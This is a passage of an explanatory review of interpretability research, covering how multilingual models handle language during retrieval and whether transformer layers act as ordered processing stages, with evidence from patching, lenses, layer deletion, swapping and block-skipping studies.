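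In one experiment, the English prompt had the form "France's capital is", and the Spanish one "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). If the model found the answer first and chose the language afterwards, some layer should represent "Paris" independently of language, and patching that layer's activation from the English prompt into the Spanish one should produce the Spanish "París". This rarely happened, and patching often produced "Berlin" in its English spelling instead. The activation carried the instruction to give a capital in English, and the model applied that instruction to the country in the Spanish prompt.

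An instruction formed in English worked on a country named in Spanish, so the country's representation must be usable across languages. Retrieving the answer, however, is tied to the output language, which is already set when retrieval begins. This is good evidence that processing is language-specific at one stage, and it counts against the simple account that these models find the answer in English and translate it at the end.

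When the prompts instead contained different questions about the same country, patching the middle layers often changed the question without changing the language. The last position thus receives the question first, the output language second and the answer third. Fierro and colleagues contrast this with the translation experiment, where the language came first. The two results are easier to reconcile than that contrast suggests, because the output language is part of the question in a translation prompt, and it arrives before the answer in both experiments. In mT5, a model with a separate encoder, the question and the language arrived at about the same depth, so the researchers could not separate them.

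Language-specific processing may also depend on the kind of word. Schut and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model wrote it. When models wrote Mandarin, the share of words for which this happened ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four models, to 71% in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama, articles and prepositions seldom did. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English, but no English equivalent appeared before "du" or "le". The lens's usual limits apply, but the difference makes sense because a French article depends on the gender of its noun, which the English word "the" does not encode.

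### A persona that differs between languages

A model may not represent everything in one shared space, despite similar results for books, capitals and sentiment. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) examined a more abstract concept, the helpful character that a chat model adopts by default. To find a direction for this assistant persona in each of 31 languages, they averaged Qwen3-32B's activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average when it played other roles.

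The cosine similarity between the English direction and those for the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Directions from two separate runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. With that much noise, identical underlying English and Swahili directions should still have a similarity of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, so noise between runs explains little of the gap for Swahili. But 0.378 is far above the near-zero similarity of two random directions. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the models only partly share the representation across languages.

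Languages with more text on the web tended to have directions closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.774). Chinese was the main exception, with a similarity of 0.621. The amount of training text is a plausible cause, but the researchers could not examine Qwen's training data. They also used machine-translated prompts that no human had checked, and poor translations could make some languages' directions look less similar to the English one than they are.

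The J-lens largely hid these differences. When the researchers broke each direction down into J-lens vectors, the first vector chosen was for an English word, "recommendations" or "policies", in 26 of the 31 languages. Considerably different directions can therefore get the same English label, which is another reason not to infer a single shared representation from English words in a lens. The differences also affected behaviour slightly. Steering the model away from the assistant persona with a language's own direction raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English direction did.

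## Testing whether layers form ordered stages

Several results so far suggest that models work in a fixed order. In the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues, the last position carried the output language before it carried the concept, and in Anthropic's arithmetic problem the model used 21 before 42. A layered account is the more general claim that successive groups of layers do different jobs, each using the results of the group before it.

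If layers form ordered stages, different layers do different jobs, and the later jobs need the results of the earlier ones. Concepts in the middle layers should then mostly affect the output indirectly, because later layers turn them into words. But two layers can also do different jobs that don't depend on each other, and the model would then work about as well if the two layers were swapped.

### A pipeline in BERT

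The best-known layered account is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, in which Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) tested whether BERT processes language in the same sequence of steps as older software. That software typically labelled parts of speech, parsed the grammar, worked out who did what to whom, and then matched pronouns to the people they refer to.

They trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe could use only the input embeddings, and each later one could also use one more layer. Write Δ(ℓ) for how much the score improves when the probe gains access to layer ℓ. Then

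expected layer = sum of ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / sum of Δ(ℓ)

Sorting the tasks by expected layer gave roughly the traditional order, with tagging parts of speech near the start and resolving pronouns near the end.

An expected layer is an average, so it can hide different patterns. If BERT resolves a label at layer 2 for half of all sentences and at layer 10 for the other half, the expected layer is 6, the same as if it always resolved the label at layer 6. Tenney and colleagues observed this kind of variation. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organization, the sports team, only after identifying its relation to "smoked", which reverses the usual order.

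Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found no conclusive support for a separation by layer. Their probe, GridLoc, accounts for token positions, random seeds and training rounds as well as layers, and they used it to find stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. Probes also can't test the second part of the claim, that BERT's later layers need what the earlier ones computed.

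### Four stages from text to prediction

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages for models that predict the next token, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

1. Detokenization: early layers combine tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers add information about meaning and context, but make little progress towards the next token.
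3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many neurons jointly raise the scores of plausible next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers lower the scores of unsuitable tokens and adjust how confident the prediction is.

The change from the second stage to the third is close to a change from indirect to direct effects. Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding to find "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons", which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the models and were most common at about 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers. Venkatesh had also found a block in the final layers that changed a roughly correct count.

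Logit lens results fit this account, since the lens's predictions got little closer to the final ones over the first half of the layers. The neurons also seem to work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained probes on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would be "ing", and probes that used several neurons did better than any that used one.

The best evidence for the first stage comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which used activation patching to find where Llama2-7B joins the pieces of English words. It found that most of the joining happens in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, sometimes through the pieces between them, and the feed-forward block then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding. The second step depends on the first, but both happen within a single layer, and the result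 covers only one model and one language.

Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, so a model can be in more than one stage at once. The stages also describe averages over many tokens, so a particular kind of token may follow a different pattern.

### Three bands in the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of Claude models into three bands. A "sensory" band takes in the text, a "workspace" band holds concepts that the J-lens can read, and a "motor" band prepares the next token. The researchers first compared how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another in each pair of layers and found three blocks of similar layers. They then looked at four other measures.

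| Measure | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model's next token is among the top lens tokens | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis (high when a few tokens far outscore the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors cover | Small | Large | Slightly larger |

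The changes occur at layers labelled 38 and 92. These labels appear to be percentages of depth, because the researchers place the changes about a third of the way through the model and shortly before the output. They warn that sampling only some of the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are, and that some models change more gradually.

All of these measures depend on the J-lens, which is a serious limitation in the early and last layers. At the last layer, the J-lens is identical to the logit lens, so it shows the next token by definition, which accounts for part of the motor band. In the early layers, the J-lens may miss concepts that are present. The R-lens gives clearer lists there, so the J-lens probably makes these layers look emptier than they are.

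It is also doubtful that every task has to go through the workspace as a stage. When the researchers removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's strongest J-lens directions and tested it on fourteen tasks, it could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But it did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarization and sonnet writing. The model evidently doesn't need the readable concepts in these layers for some tasks, though it may still use other information there.

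### A word between two countries

The researchers tested the first boundary with a measurement that doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

mixed embedding = (1 − α)·(embedding of B) + α·(embedding of A)

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at that position in every layer. Write x₀ for the activation with pure B, x₁ for the one with pure A and x for the one with the mixture. The position of x on the line between them is

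share = (x − x₀)·(x₁ − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)·(x₁ − x₀)

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α, the proportion of A in the mixture, so a mixture with 40% of A gave a share of around 0.4. From about layer 38, the share stayed near 0 until α reached some value, then jumped to near 1. The test covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

This is better evidence for the boundary than the lens measures are, because a faulty lens could not have produced it. However, the model never receives mixed embeddings in normal use, and Grant and colleagues showed that such activations can make a network behave unusually. The experiment also tests only one kind of word and only the first boundary.

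The lens showed ambiguous countries by layer 38 and unambiguous ones after only a few layers. How early a concept becomes readable therefore depends partly on how clear the input is.

### Deleting layers and swapping neighbours

Lad and colleagues tested whether each layer needs the exact result of the previous one by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, except when the change involved the first or last layers. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

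Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

Lad and colleagues list this sensitivity as a sign of detokenization, but they also describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token. Without the first layer, all later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. Deleting it could therefore ruin the model's output even if the model joined word pieces in other layers.

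The robustness of the middle layers is equally ambiguous. A stage that spans ten layers can lose one and still perform most of its function, and swapping neighbouring layers mostly changes the order within a stage. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against a pipeline in which every layer is a separate step, but much weaker evidence against one with a few broad stages.

### Different jobs in no fixed order

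*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two tests that researchers often treat as one. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place, so the model runs one layer twice and loses the other. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run, but at each other's depth. For both tests, Garcia measures the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones. Replacement can go in either direction, so Garcia tries both and keeps the larger value.

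The difference is easiest to see with two neighbouring layers. Write g₁(x) and g₂(x) for what they add to the stream x.

normal order: x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

interchange: x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x))

replacement of the first layer: x + g₂(x) + g₂(x + g₂(x))

Suppose the first layer always adds a vector a to its input x, and the second always adds b. Both orders give x + a + b, so the interchange distance is zero. Replacing the first layer with a copy of the second gives x + 2b, which may be very different. The two layers perform different computations, but neither depends on the other's output.

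The difference g₂(x + g₁(x)) − g₂(x) is the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first layer, so it is the first layer's indirect effect through the second. If this dependence is weak in both orders, swapping the layers changes little. A small interchange distance therefore suggests weak dependence, although later layers could also make up for a larger difference.

Garcia tested all 276 pairs of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers on 100 prompts. Replacing either of layers 4 and 5 with the other gave a distance of at most 0.036, the smallest of any pair. Distances were below 0.10 for 98 pairs, including most pairs within layers 3 to 12. The distance between layers 0 and 1 was 2.60. The two tests agree in GPT-2 Medium but not in other models.

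| Model | Smallest distance, replacement | Smallest distance, interchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.036 | About 0.036 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.171 | 0.056 |

In Qwen3-8B, none of the 102 pairs fell below 0.10 under replacement, while 18 did under interchange. Garcia also used each test to choose three layers to remove. Removing the layers chosen by interchange raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 10.2%, while removing those chosen by replacement raised it by 48.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two increases were similar, at 40.3% and 39.1%.

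In Pythia-1.4B, the average difference between replacement and interchange distances for neighbouring layers rose from 0.034 before training to 0.403 at the end. Training seems to give layers different functions without making the order of neighbouring layers matter much.

Order matters more for layers that are farther apart. In Qwen3-8B, swapping neighbouring layers was about half as disruptive as replacement (a ratio of 0.49), while swapping layers three apart was about as disruptive as replacement (0.98). This fits a loose sequence better than a strict pipeline or an unordered set of layers.

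The preprint reports conflicting distances for layers 22 and 23 of GPT-2 Medium. It puts the distance below 0.10 for every pair of neighbouring layers except 0 and 1, which is 22 of the 23 pairs, but above 2.0 for every pair that includes layer 23, the last layer. The broad contrast between the two tests doesn't depend on this pair, but the exact figures need independent confirmation.

### Skipping and repeating blocks

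Stages should also be detectable when researchers remove or repeat several layers at once. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped or repeated each possible block of consecutive layers in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy collapsed when the block crossed layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 did little harm, and repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy slightly.

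Comparing the token distributions from different layers revealed the same two boundaries. Two methods agreeing on the same depths is fairly good evidence that the boundaries are real in this model, but it doesn't show what the layers on either side of them do.

Westerhoff and colleagues then repeated a study by Li and colleagues (2026) that used a search to find a separate sequence of layers for each question. The search can skip blocks of up to four layers or run them several times. On the easiest mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B answered 48.2% correctly with its normal sequence, and the search found a sequence that gave the right answer for 88.5%. On the hardest questions, the figures were 9.4% and 46.7%.

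These success rates don't measure how well a model could do in practice, because the search checks each attempt against the right answer, and with enough attempts some altered sequence may produce it by luck. In a fairer comparison that gave both methods five attempts, the five sequences that had worked best on other questions together solved 43% of new questions on average, compared with 37% for five random samples from the normal model. When the researchers trained a small network to choose a sequence for each question, its first choice was always the normal one.

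In five of six models, harder questions more often needed repeated layers. Part of this increase follows from the normal sequence failing more often. For Qwen3-8B, the normal sequence solved roughly 54% of the solvable questions at the easiest level and 20% at the hardest, so the rest needed some change to the sequence. Harder questions may also need more steps of computation, but that wouldn't explain why the share that needed skipped layers also rose in four of the models.

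In successful sequences with at least two changes, undoing one change made the answer wrong again 45 to 67% of the time, depending on the model. The search corrected wrong answers that were close to the right one about 1.5 times as often as unrelated ones. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the changes mostly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached. The results show that a model can sometimes benefit from a different order, but not that it normally uses one.

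### How much of the depth models use

On a strict layered account, a question with more steps should use more layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use additional depth to combine intermediate results when questions have more steps. Relative to the size of the residual stream, layers in the second half added much less than those in the first, with a clear change between the halves. Skipping second-half layers also disrupted later computation and the output less.

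A late block can change the stream proportionally less than an early one, even though Lad and colleagues had found that the feed-forward blocks' outputs grow with depth and are largest near the end. They measured the outputs' absolute size, and the stream itself usually grows from layer to layer, so a larger output can be a smaller fraction of the stream.

The findings on multi-hop questions are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's arithmetic experiment, in which the steps followed one another at increasing depth, but the experiments used different models and questions. A model could also use the result of one step in the next without needing more layers overall, for example by doing some steps in parallel. Csordás and colleagues conclude that deeper models mainly use their extra layers for finer adjustments, which is compatible with short chains of dependent steps.

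One experiment suggests that a model can tolerate losing a middle layer after training and still need it. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer models that could skip middle layers for easy tokens. For the same estimated amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. The models were small, so larger ones might benefit from skipping layers.

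*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined six models that predict values in tables. They showed stages similar to those in language models but less pronounced, and they were more sensitive to swapped layers. Yet a model trained to run a single layer repeatedly performed about as well as a six-layer model, so stages of computation don't require a different set of weights for each stage. In language models, however, Balef and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a single layer severely reduced performance. This fits Garcia's finding that layers that still work when reordered may be poor substitutes for one another.

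### An audio model that loses one layer at a time

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* extends the deletion test to Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes sound as well as text. The researchers removed each of its 48 main layers in turn and tested the model on 40 clips. Removing the first layer reduced accuracy by 65 percentage points, while removing any interior layer reduced it by at most 10. With the first layer excluded, the average change within each of the three bands was at most one point.

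With 40 clips, a difference of 10 points is only four answers, so the test could easily miss moderate effects. The test also removed only one layer at a time. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing layers 5, 13 and 15 together raised perplexity by 22.3%, more than the 17% total from adding up the increases when each was removed alone. The audio model might likewise stay accurate without any one interior layer but not without several.

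To find out which ability each layer supports, the researchers removed layers one at a time and tested the model on a clip about the Kennedy assassination. Removing either of the first two layers stopped the lens from showing "assassination" at the audio positions. Removing the last layer stopped the model from giving a valid answer. No single deletion kept the answer from appearing in the lens. This suggests that the first layers process sound, the last layer produces words, and recall is spread across the layers between, but the evidence comes from one clip.

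The study also patched whole bands of layers. The researchers silenced ten clips that the model could answer only with sound, then restored the original activations at the audio positions. Restoring the early band recovered the answer for all ten clips, the middle band for nine and the late band for none. The necessary information had evidently moved from the audio positions to other positions before the late layers. This supports an order in which information moves between positions, but it is weaker evidence about what the late layers do, because they could still be turning that information into an answer at the last position.

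### Why stages come apart

The first reason is that the residual stream still carries the outputs of all earlier layers to later ones when researchers delete a layer in between. The architecture allows later layers to depend on earlier ones but doesn't require it.

Layers also duplicate work. Lad and colleagues suspect that training turns the network into a collection of shallower routes whose contributions add up, which would explain why removing a layer seldom matters. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing one, can also hide the effect of removing it.

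Different inputs can reach the same step at different depths. The audio study compared clips that the model answered correctly from sound but wrongly from its own written caption. In the 73 caption runs, the wrong concept took over at a median of 12% of the model's depth. In 46 of them it did so within the sensory band, so layers that should only be taking in the input already contained something close to a conclusion. The study used the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, so the exact depths are uncertain. Still, a single layer number can't describe both these early conclusions and the late intermediate results in Anthropic's arithmetic problem. The parallel routes from Dallas to Austin are another difficulty, since one answer may depend on both a short path and a longer one.

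Computation is also spread over token positions. If a prompt names an animal in its fifth word and asks about its legs in the fifteenth, the model may have identified the animal at the fifth position by layer 10, while layer 10 at the fifteenth position is still combining the pieces of a word. Layer 10 therefore has no single role across the prompt. In the audio model, only 4 to 30% of the audio positions carried the relevant concept in the middle band. Averaging over positions would have made the concept hard to detect, and reading only the last position would not have shown where it came from.

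Finally, a long answer takes many passes. A model with 36 layers that writes 100 tokens runs all 36 layers 100 times. Each pass after the first starts with a token that the previous pass produced, so the last stage of one pass comes before the first stage of the next. When Anthropic's researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model moved through its answer. This progress happens across tokens, so the order of layers within one pass cannot describe it.

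### When any algorithm fits

A more basic problem with testing a layered account is that, with enough freedom, researchers can make almost any account pass. To show that a network follows an algorithm, researchers look for a causal abstraction, which is a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables under which changing an activation has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for a direction in the activations that matches one variable.

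Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a mapping without limits can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also found mappings that reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task, the one with Mary and John, in language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

In the simplified case where every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex mapping can recover the whole input from the activation, compute the algorithm's next step itself and convert the result into an activation that leads to the required output. Such a mapping could match "step one" to layer 5 and "step two" to layer 10, or to any other layers that keep the inputs distinct, even if the network doesn't compute those steps.

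To answer this objection, researchers have to restrict the mapping. They can require it to be linear and use few dimensions, fit it on some inputs and test it on others, and check that it fails on a network with random weights. The J-lens has an advantage here because its matrices come from average derivatives over unrelated text, and nobody adjusted them to make 21 appear before 42.

A linear mapping, however, will miss any concept that the model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be without an assumption about how networks encode information. Requiring the mapping to be linear also doesn't rule out false results, since Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions with a linear method. An account of ordered steps therefore needs convincing reasons for the limits it places on the mapping.

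### What remains of the stages

The evidence for distinct stages is strongest at the beginning and end of a model. Layers there are hard to remove or move without hurting performance, and Busigin and Pinter have also traced a specific mechanism at the beginning. Most studies find one or more changes in between, but at different depths.

| Study | Model | What changes | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
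| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi | Prediction neurons appear, then become less common | 50% and 90% |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude | The lens shows lasting concepts, then the next token | 38% and 92% |
| Garcia | GPT-2 Medium | A group of similar layers begins, then ends | 13% and 54% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The harm from skipping or repeating blocks changes | 17% and 69% |

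Some of this variation comes from using different models. But Lad and colleagues also studied GPT-2 Medium, and only the change near the middle of that model closely matches one in Garcia's results. The methods probably detect different properties, such as how well layers can replace one another, how readable concepts are, or how strongly neurons directly affect the logits, and these need not change together.

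The idea of ordered steps holds up better for individual computations, such as those in induction heads and Anthropic's arithmetic problem, than for whole groups of layers. In both examples, researchers showed that one step depends on another by identifying what passes between them or by intervening at different depths. For a new concept, the layer where it is represented gives a reasonable first guess about whether it still affects the output through later layers. To confirm the guess, researchers would need to intervene on the concept at the position where the model uses it, first letting later components respond and then holding them fixed.
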